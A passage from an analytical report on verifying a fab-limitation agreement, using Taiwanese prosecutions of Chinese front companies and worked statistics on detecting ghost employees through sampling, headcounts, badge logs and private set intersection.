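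| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| August 2025 | 16 | – | – |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reports that the bureau has counted 166 such cases in about six years. In October 2026, prosecutors in Taipei sought an 18-month prison sentence for a man accused of running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip firm, according to Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm* (2026).

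The best-known company in the March 2025 round was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The bureau said SMIC had set up a subsidiary in Taiwan that posed as a Samoan firm, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*. Asia Business Daily's *Eleven Chinese Companies Identified for Illegally Recruiting R&D Talent from Taiwan* dates the subsidiary to 2010, about 15 years before the announcement. The allegation against SMIC remains a suspicion. Two less famous cases that reached court show more clearly how investigators identify a hidden employer.

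### Seventy-nine new employees in one day

The first case concerns chips that control a phone's screen and touch sensor. On 16 April 2020 the American company Synaptics completed the sale of its Asian business in these chips for $120 million. The buyer was a company in the British Virgin Islands, 70% owned by a subsidiary of Will Semiconductor, a Shanghai firm that also owned the chip designer OmniVision.

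Will needed the Synaptics engineers in Taiwan to continue their work. An August 2025 judgment of the Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院) describes how OmniVision's finance chief arranged this. Fannsee, an American company, first tried to register a branch in Taiwan but did not get approval. The finance chief then recruited the owner of a small Taiwanese equipment-leasing company who had no background in chip design. The owner renamed the company, which appears in English documents as Cheer Solution, and took over the engineers, who stayed in the same office with the same equipment.

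Labour-insurance data from September 2020 showed that the company had insured nobody from 2017 until April 2020. Between 17 April and July 2020 it enrolled 89 people, 81 of them from Synaptics. It enrolled 79 of those 81 on 17 April, the day after the sale.

There is no sign that any of these entries was false. The people were real and Cheer Solution was their legal employer, so the entries were suspicious only as a group, and checking each name against the registry would have found nothing wrong.

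The insurance data may not have been the first clue. In April 2020 a law firm wrote letters about the deal, one enclosing Will's public announcement of the purchase, and Taiwan's investment authority had the letters by 18 May. The insurance data also could not show who controlled Cheer Solution. Bank records were more useful for that, because they showed that Fannsee sent the company about $20.9 million, almost all of its funding, between April 2020 and March 2023.

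Investigators searched offices and homes on 28 July 2023. They found emails showing that a manager at OmniVision's Taiwanese subsidiary handled Cheer Solution's payroll. Another OmniVision manager had a file listing Cheer Solution's staff and their work-pass numbers. Former Synaptics engineers testified that their work went to the OmniVision group.

The evidence came from insurance records, money transfers and searches, and the two managers on trial confessed. The Hsinchu court fined the company NT$500,000 and gave the men sentences of five and six months, which they could convert into fines. It suspended the five-month sentence. Cheer Solution was still operating at the time of the judgment.

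### A licensed company run from Beijing

The second front was the Taiwanese subsidiary of Availink, a Cayman Islands company. In 2015 Availink bought a Taiwanese firm's business designing chips for television set-top boxes. The science park in Hsinchu licensed the new subsidiary as a foreign investment. In February 2026 the Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院) ruled that a sister company in Beijing had been running the subsidiary.

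The court relied heavily on evidence of routine administration. Employees clocked in and requested leave through a phone app, and the accountant's leave requests went to a manager in Beijing. The personnel office in Taiwan uploaded the payroll to a bank's website, but a finance manager in Beijing had to release the money. Department heads in Beijing also did some of the staff reviews.

The general manager argued that multinational groups commonly share work in this way, and that American and Hong Kong shareholders owned more than 88% of the group. The Hsinchu District Court acquitted him in March 2025, but the High Court overturned the acquittal and sentenced him to eight months in prison. It held that the shareholders' nationality was irrelevant and that a valid licence did not make the company's later conduct legal.

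Since two courts could disagree about who was running a licensed company, an agreement on fabs should define control by facts that inspectors can check. Inspectors could ask every contractor at a declared fab who approves its staff's leave and who releases their pay. If a maintenance firm's engineers needed permission from someone at an unrelated research institute to take a day off, the institute might be directing their work.

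Prosecutors allege that a third firm, Novosense Microelectronics, left its employees out of Taiwan's insurance records. According to Focus Taiwan's *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan*, it paid them in US dollars through personnel agencies in Singapore and Hong Kong. Inspectors looking only for a wrong employer would miss these people, and would have to look for engineers who had stopped paying insurance contributions but still received regular pay from abroad.

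### False name or false employer

A false name breaks the link between an engineer and their records. The real engineer seems to have stopped working, while the alias has a job but no earlier history. With a false employer, the engineer's name, face and career are genuine, and only the entry for the present job is misleading. Reconciling the records is better at finding false names than false employers, because it detects entries that do not match.

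| Evidence | False name | False employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social-insurance registry | The real person's contributions stop, or the alias has no early career | Each name matches, but colleagues may all have moved to one new firm |
| Payroll and bank transfers | Pay goes to an account with little history | The money comes from a company with no clear reason to pay |
| Approvals of leave and pay | Usually none | Someone outside the company gives them |
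| Old photographs or fingerprints | They match a different name | None, since the identity is genuine |
| Former colleagues | They recognise the face | They may know who really directs the work |

A false employer can also distort the subtraction more than an alias does. An engineer with a false employer seems to have an ordinary job, so inspectors subtract that person. An engineer who works at a secret site under an alias stays in the residual pool under the real name, unless the state also lists that name at a declared job.

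Suppose a country has 900 lithography engineers, and inspectors have traced 850 of them to declared jobs, leaving 50 unaccounted for. If 79 of the 850 work for a front company that staffs a secret fab, the number unaccounted for should be 129. Inspectors would not find this error by checking that all 850 people exist and are insured by the employers they name.

Inspectors could search the registry for groups of workers who changed employers together. A company that had insured nobody for three years and then enrolled dozens of people from one employer would deserve questions, especially if those people shared a scarce speciality. Ordinary takeovers produce the same pattern, so inspectors would need to see the sale contract and find out where the new employer's money came from. A state that expected this search could move its engineers a few at a time through several firms.

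Taiwan's investigators could search homes, seize phones and laptops, and use the central bank's records of foreign transfers. They also had an honest registry, kept by a government that wanted to find the fronts. Even so, the searches came almost three years after the insurance data on Cheer Solution. A state running its own front could forge registry entries and warn the managers before inspectors arrived. The bureau's 166 cases of suspected fronts also do not show how many it missed.

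Witnesses would also be harder to find. Cheer Solution's engineers could tell Taiwanese investigators whom they worked for, but the Shenzhen recruits had been told that their work was classified under national security. Treaty inspectors would therefore depend more on pay approvals and bank transfers, and would need the right to see these records at the fab, its contractors and former engineers' new employers.

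## A worked reconciliation at a declared fab

Suppose a state declares a fab and gives inspectors a staff list of 3,000 shift workers, of whom 150 are ghost employees and 2,850 are real. The inspectors know the total but not how many are real. They can compare records, ask to see people by name and count the people in the building, but unlike the investigators in Taiwan, they can't search homes or seize phones.

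The fab is invented, but its shift pattern is common in the industry. Intel has its technicians work 12-hour shifts, three days one week and four the next. Intel's job advertisement *New Mexico Experienced Manufacturing Technician* (2024) offers places on four crews. In Arizona, TSMC changes shifts at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Someone who averages three and a half 12-hour shifts a week works 42 of the week's 168 hours, so about a quarter of the workforce is on duty at any moment.

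### Matching the list to payroll and the registry

Each name on the list should have a payroll entry and a current contribution in the social-insurance registry. Some genuine entries will fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a missed deadline or labour dispatch. If 2% do, inspectors will have 57 cases to explain. At two hours each, that is about three weeks' work for one inspector.

After those three weeks, the inspector may not have found a single ghost, because a state that prepared its false entries carefully would have made all 150 match. Ghosts would then make up 5.1% of the 2,943 names that matched, compared with 5% of the original list, so the inspector learns almost nothing from a match about whether a name is a ghost.

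Unusually clean records are a slightly better clue. A department of 150 real people has about a 5% chance of showing no mismatches (0.98^150). In a fab with twenty such departments, one would probably show none by luck. Inspectors could reasonably call more people from a department with no mismatches, but could not accuse anyone on that basis.

Comparing more records also produces more innocent mismatches. If inspectors made three comparisons, each with an independent 2% error rate, about 168 real workers would fail at least one. The extra comparisons might catch a careless forger, or a manager who had invented employees to steal their wages. Against a careful state, this step helps mainly by making the state commit to details. Once it has given each ghost an identity number, a crew, a job and a photograph, it can't easily change them when inspectors ask to meet the person.

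### Calling people by name

Inspectors next draw names at random from the list and ask to see those people. The first name they draw has a 2,850 in 3,000 chance of being real. If it is, the second has a 2,849 in 2,999 chance, and so on. For a list of N names with d ghosts, the chance that a sample of n names contains no ghost is

P(no ghost) = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

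With 150 ghosts, this falls just below 5% at n = 58. A sample of 58 names therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one ghost. With only 30 ghosts, inspectors would need 284 names for the same chance. A common shortcut,

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

gives 60 and 286, which is slightly more than necessary.

Nuclear inspectors choose their sample sizes by similar reasoning. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA considers the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. An agreement on fabs would need its own threshold, the number of missing people that would make a difference to a secret fab.

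That number depends on the skill. Suppose the 3,000 include 60 lithography engineers, six of them ghosts. A sample of 58 from the whole list would contain about one lithography engineer, who would probably be real. Inspectors would have to call 23 of the 60 to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one ghost. With a group this small, they might as well ask to see all 60.

Finding a ghost shows that the list is false but gives only a rough idea of how many ghosts it contains. If three of the 58 turned out to be ghosts, the best estimate for the whole list would be about 155, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30 to 430. Finding none would not show that there were none. Sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent", according to an international standard for inspecting plant shipments, available from the North American Plant Protection Organization. A sample can show only that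 the rate is below some level, with a stated confidence. If all 58 were genuine, the list would probably have fewer than 150 ghosts.

These figures hold only if the state has no stand-ins ready to answer to a ghost's name and too little notice to fetch someone from another site. Taiwan's chip industry shows how easily a company can move its people. Wccftech's *TSMC Restricts Daily Operations As Pandemic Causes It To Lose NT$389 Billion* mentions buses that carry TSMC's employees between districts. If a secret site were an hour away by such a bus, inspectors would have to see each person within the hour.

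Most of the 58 would be off duty at any given time, so inspectors would do better to draw names from the roster of the crew at work, as suggested for Belgium's building sites. They should also draw about 15 names from each of the four crews. Otherwise the state could put all 150 ghosts on one crew and hope inspectors came on another day.

Of the 58 people, five or six real employees would be on leave, and about three would be ghosts. The state would say that both groups were on leave. Inspectors could ask to meet them when they returned, but that would give the state days to find stand-ins for the ghosts. Recording a photograph or fingerprint of each person when the state first submitted the list would make this much harder, because the state would need the stand-ins by then.

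### Counting whoever is there

Instead of calling names, inspectors could turn up unannounced, identify everyone in the building and cross them off the list. If one crew in four is on duty and 10% of its members are on leave, the chance that a particular real worker is present at a random moment is

0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225

The chance of missing that person on every one of k independent visits is 0.775^k. The number of real workers whom inspectors have never seen falls slowly:

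| Random visits | Real workers never seen | Ghosts never seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,209 | 150 |
| 6 | 618 | 150 |
| 12 | 134 | 150 |
| 24 | 6 | 150 |

After 12 monthly visits, inspectors would have 284 names they had never matched to anyone on site, and almost half would belong to real people. The counts alone could not separate those people from the invented names. Twenty-four visits would be enough if absences were independent, but they are not really. If 57 people were on parental leave or seriously ill all year, inspectors would not see them however often they came.

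Better timing would help more than extra visits. At a shift change, inspectors at the gate meet one crew leaving and another arriving. Two such visits, one in each half of the week, would cover all four crews and miss only the people on leave. Six visits, or three full rounds, would leave about three real workers unseen if leave were independent from one round to the next, plus anyone away for the whole period. Inspectors would have to identify nearly 1,300 people per visit. With ten checkpoints and 15 seconds per person, this would take about half an hour, which tired technicians could tolerate six times a year.

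Fabs also count their own people in emergencies. At its Taiwanese sites, TSMC has an evacuation roll-call app that employees use to report where they are. An evacuation drill would bring people out of the cleanroom, so inspectors could identify them without seeing the machines. But someone could report a location for an absent colleague, so inspectors would have to check faces at the assembly point. The fab would also resist surprise drills if they interrupted production.

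Headcounts are much less effective at detecting diverted workers. Someone who spends half their shifts at a secret site has an 11.25% chance of being at the declared fab at a random moment, and about a 60% chance of being seen no more than once in 12 random visits. But about 600 of the fab's 2,850 full-time workers (21%) would also be seen no more than once. Inspectors can't investigate 600 people on such weak evidence, and would need a record that covers every day.

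### Records made for production

The badge log is such a record. Over 13 weeks, a shift worker should have about 45 shifts, or 41 after leave. A worker diverted half the time would have about 20. Few full-time workers would come close to 20 without a long absence, which the fab should be able to document. The log can separate full-time from half-time workers because it contains dozens of observations of each person, whereas 12 random visits would yield fewer than three.

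The fab controls its badge log, though, so inspectors should compare it with records that the fab needs for making chips. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an account of how fabs use data, describes several such records. An engineer who wants to change a process has to propose the change and get approval to run experimental wafers, then review the results and ask for approval to apply the change to every wafer. When a test result looks wrong, engineers search the machines' signals and maintenance history for the cause.

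| Record | Worker who spends half their shifts at another site | Worker who supports another fab from their desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate badge log | About half the usual entries | No gap |
| Cleanroom entries | About half the usual number | Possibly few, as in many desk jobs |
| Machine log-ins and repair slips | About half the usual number | Possibly few |
| Approvals of process changes | Fewer than colleagues have | Fewer, or some for machines this fab does not own |
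| Safety training | Missed sessions or lapsed permits | No gap |
| Company bus bookings | Trips to places with no declared site | No gap |

Some companies already connect these records. TSMC links its contractors' safety training to its door-access and work-permit systems, so a permit for high-risk work is not valid until the holder has passed an online test. If the door log shows a contractor entering a high-risk area with no training record, either the system failed or someone added the log entry by hand. During the pandemic, according to Wccftech, TSMC also planned to record the names, ranks and times of meeting attendees. An engineer whose badge was in the building every day but who attended no meetings in a quarter would be worth visiting.

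A state could fill the gaps by crediting diverted workers with other people's work. A technician might log in to one machine under their own name and to the next under an absent colleague's. The repairs would be real and the machines' signals would match them, so no comparison of files would reveal the deception. Inspectors would have to walk to the machines. They could choose currently active log-ins and check whether the person at each machine is the one named on the screen. If 5% of log-ins were under false names, 59 such checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

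Total hours are a poor substitute for these checks. TSMC uses total working hours to calculate its injury rates, and reported about 170 million for 2025. If 5% of a fab's listed staff were ghosts, it might report 5% fewer hours per listed person than a similar fab, but overtime, hiring and new construction could easily cause a difference of that size.

### Staff who support another fab remotely

An engineer can spend all day at a declared fab while working remotely for a secret one. Chip companies have shown that remote fab work is practical. IndustryWeek's *A Look at Intel's Approach to Remote Operation* reports that during the pandemic some of Intel's technicians monitored and controlled factory operations from home. Equipment suppliers also used remote diagnostics to help maintain the machines. Jeff Walsh, who managed Intel's manufacturing IT, said the company was considering running more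 of its operations centrally rather than at each site.

Other companies routinely link their sites. Infineon, a German chipmaker, opened a fab in Villach, Austria, in 2021 and described it and its Dresden site as a virtual mega-factory (Infineon 2021). Jochen Hanebeck, then its chief operations officer, said that this let Infineon control the two sites "as if they were one factory" and quickly move production between them, according to Evertiq. When Infineon opened another fab in Dresden, the link to Villach made it much faster to approve processes and products there, as Silicon Semiconductor's *Infineon opens Dresden fab* reports. Such help would be especially valuable to a secret fab, because its staff would be trying to copy a process that already works elsewhere.

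Remote staff may work at sites that are not fabs. GlobalFoundries' *GF 2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) describes an office in Bangalore, the company's largest site without manufacturing, whose staff support its fabs in other countries, including through technology development and support for manufacturing operations. Staff lists that covered only fabs would miss such people, leaving them in the residual pool even though they had ordinary declared jobs.

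Neither a headcount nor a badge log can detect remote support. If 100 process engineers each worked one day a week for a secret fab from their usual desks, the secret fab would have the equivalent of 20 full-time engineers, and all 100 would pass the checks described so far. Their approvals and machine log-ins might fall by a fifth, but these counts already vary by more than that between engineers. Inspectors could look for files about machines the declared fab doesn't own, or for unexplained connections to outside networks. But the state could give the engineers separate computers, and the declared fab's owner would object to foreigners reading its process files.

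A TSMC executive said that during the pandemic only equipment engineers had to be at its fabs, while others could oversee operations from Taiwan or even the United States, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*. A secret fab would therefore need its own equipment engineers. Inspectors should count an equipment engineer's confirmed hours at a declared fab as hours unavailable to a secret one. They should be less confident of this for a process engineer who works mostly at a screen.

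Legitimate remote work would be easier to rule out if the staff list had a column for the other fabs each person supports. Both fabs should have records of a declared arrangement. If an engineer in Dresden approves a change in Villach, the approval should appear in Villach's files too.

### Contractors

The 3,000 names cover only the fab's own shift workers, and many other people pass through the gate. TSMC reports a workforce of 90,557 and says an average of 57,737 contractors entered and left its facilities each day in 2025. At the same ratio, the invented fab would have about 1,900 contractors a day, though TSMC's contractor figure includes people building new fabs in Taiwan and so overstates the number at a finished fab.

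Asia Business Daily's *This Year, 170,000 Increase in Large Corporation Employees* (2024) gives a lower figure for South Korea, where dispatched and outsourced workers made up 17.7% of the workforce at firms with at least 300 employees, across all industries. At that share, the invented fab would have about 650 such workers. Inspectors should therefore plan for several hundred to two thousand people whose pay and insurance records belong to other companies.

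GlobalFoundries added recruitment agencies and on-site cleaning, security and canteen firms to its list of major suppliers for 2024. It reviews some of these suppliers' documents, and in 2024 it found 27 breaches of its labour and other standards. The reviews mostly cover how suppliers treat workers, but they show that a fab owner can get records from its contractors when its contracts require it.

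A canteen worker matters far less to the subtraction than a machine supplier's engineer. Inspectors could sort contractors by the doors their passes open. Contractors with regular cleanroom access would go on the staff list, and inspectors would call them by name along with the fab's own staff. For the rest, a daily list at the gate would probably be enough, with an occasional check that they do the jobs listed.

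### Comparing lists without exchanging names

Inspectors will sometimes hold names that they don't want to reveal. Suppose foreign suppliers have given inspectors a list of 200 engineers whom the suppliers trained to run the fab's machines. If the state saw that list, it could add any missing engineers to its own. The state may also refuse to hand over its staff list with everyone's identity number. Each side wants to find out how many names are on both lists without showing its own list to the other.

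An obvious solution is to replace each identity number with a hash, a code calculated by a public formula. The same number always gives the same code, which makes matching easy. The codes also look safe to exchange, because nobody can run the formula backwards.

There are too few possible identity numbers for hashing to conceal them. A Chinese number contains a six-digit area code, a date of birth, a three-digit sequence number and a final check character calculated from the rest. About 3,000 area codes, 18,000 working-age birth dates and 1,000 sequence numbers give about 54 billion possibilities. A single graphics card can calculate more than a billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in about a minute and recover every number on the list. Mixing in a password that both sides know would not help, because either side could still run the search.

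Private set intersection solves this problem by letting two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. *Private Set Intersection* (2019) illustrates this with one list containing a, b, c and d, and another containing a, c, e, f, g and h. The lists share a and c, and the owner of the first list should learn nothing about the other four entries on the second.

One method, described in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022), gives each party a secret key. Call the inspectors' key a and the state's key b, and let H(x) be the hash of identity number x. The comparison has four steps:

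1. The inspectors calculate H(x)^a for each of their 200 names and send the results to the state.
2. The state raises each result to the power b and returns it, giving (H(x)^a)^b.
3. The state also sends H(y)^b for each name y on its staff list, in random order.
4. The inspectors raise those to the power a, giving (H(y)^b)^a, and look for values that appear in both sets.

Applying the two keys in either order gives the same result, so a shared name produces the same final value on both sides. The method uses arithmetic that makes it infeasible to work out a key from the result. Neither side can test guesses against the other's list, because calculating the codes requires the other side's key. In this version only the inspectors learn which names match. Other versions reveal only the number of matches, which is enough to calculate a list's coverage as described for Iraq.

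The method finds only exact matches, so one mistyped digit makes a real engineer look missing. Inspectors could abuse it by entering thousands of guessed numbers to discover who works at the fab, so the parties would have to agree on a maximum list length. A powerful enough quantum computer could break this kind of encryption, which matters if a rival stores the messages for twenty years. An agreement meant to last that long should use a version designed to resist quantum computers.

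The comparison doesn't show that the lists are true, because if the state enters 150 ghost employees, it will process their numbers like any others. But it could remove one honest reason for refusing a check. For example, two rival chipmakers could use it to find out whether any engineer is on both their staff lists without showing each other the rest.

### What inspectors may enter and see

Every calculation so far assumes that inspectors can reach the staff quickly, which existing treaties don't always allow. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider access to a country's nuclear sites, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. A day is long enough to bring an engineer back from almost anywhere in a country. Two hours is much better, but still long enough if the secret site is nearby.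 The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives in the country.

Both treaties also provide for managed access, which lets a state protect secrets while it admits inspectors. Under the chemical convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove papers. It may also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

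Managed access would suit a headcount at a fab quite well. Inspectors need to see only faces, so the owner could cover screens and machines and bring people to a meeting room within a few minutes of hearing their names. Managed access would suit checks of machine log-ins less well, because inspectors need to see a name on the screen. The fab could set up a display that showed only the machine's number, the user and the time. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the display was connected to the real machine, perhaps by asking the user to log out and watching the name disappear.

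Permanent monitoring at the gate would remove most of the timing problem. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If inspectors had their own identity reader at each of the invented fab's gates, every real worker who was not on leave would pass one within about a week. After a few months, nearly all the names the readers had never recorded would be ghosts or people on long-term leave. The readers would also produce a badge log that the fab could not edit.

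Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and recommend much the same division of labour for AI, with continuous monitoring first and site inspections to follow up anomalies. They add that states have historically avoided requesting challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator, and they therefore recommend that an anomaly trigger an inspection automatically. At a fab, the trigger might be a listed worker whom the gate readers had not recorded for 60 days. The parties would have to set this threshold carefully, since an honest fab always has some people on long leave.

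Gate readers would be expensive and intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Chip companies already allow some outside auditors to check labour records. GlobalFoundries has had them at its fabs in Dresden, New York and Vermont under an industry scheme that includes confidential interviews with workers and a review of records. But the companies volunteered for these audits, and the auditors did not work for a rival government.

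### What undetected ghosts do to the residual pool

If up to g of the declared people could be ghosts whom inspectors have missed, the residual pool lies between

Q − D and Q − D + g

In the illustration at the start, the state declared 96,000 people, which left a pool of 4,000. Suppose the 96,000 work at 32 fabs like this one. If each fab had 150 undetected ghosts, there would be 4,800 ghosts in total, and the true pool would be 8,800.

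A clean result at every fab would rule that out. Suppose inspectors called 58 people at each of the 32 fabs and found all 1,856 of them. It would be a mistake to allow for 150 ghosts at each fab, because inspectors would have had to miss them by chance at all 32. The combined sample would give 95% confidence that the whole country had no more than about 150 ghosts. The pool would then be between 4,000 and 4,150.

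Restrictions on access could undo most of that precision. If each fab had one closed building, and the state listed 150 people there whom inspectors could not call, all 4,800 of those names might be false, and the upper limit would return to about 8,950. Unconfirmed hours have a similar effect. Even if the list had no false names, declared staff who spent 2% of their working time on a secret fab, in person or remotely, would add the equivalent of 1,920 full-time people.

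A national limit of 150 ghosts may also be too loose for a scarce skill. In the earlier example of 900 lithography engineers, inspectors had traced 850 to declared jobs, leaving 50 unaccounted for. If all 150 possible ghosts were among those 850, 200 engineers would be unaccounted for. Inspectors could narrow this range by calling 219 of the 850 by name. If they found all 219, there would probably be fewer than ten ghosts in the group, and between 50 and 60 engineers would be unaccounted for.
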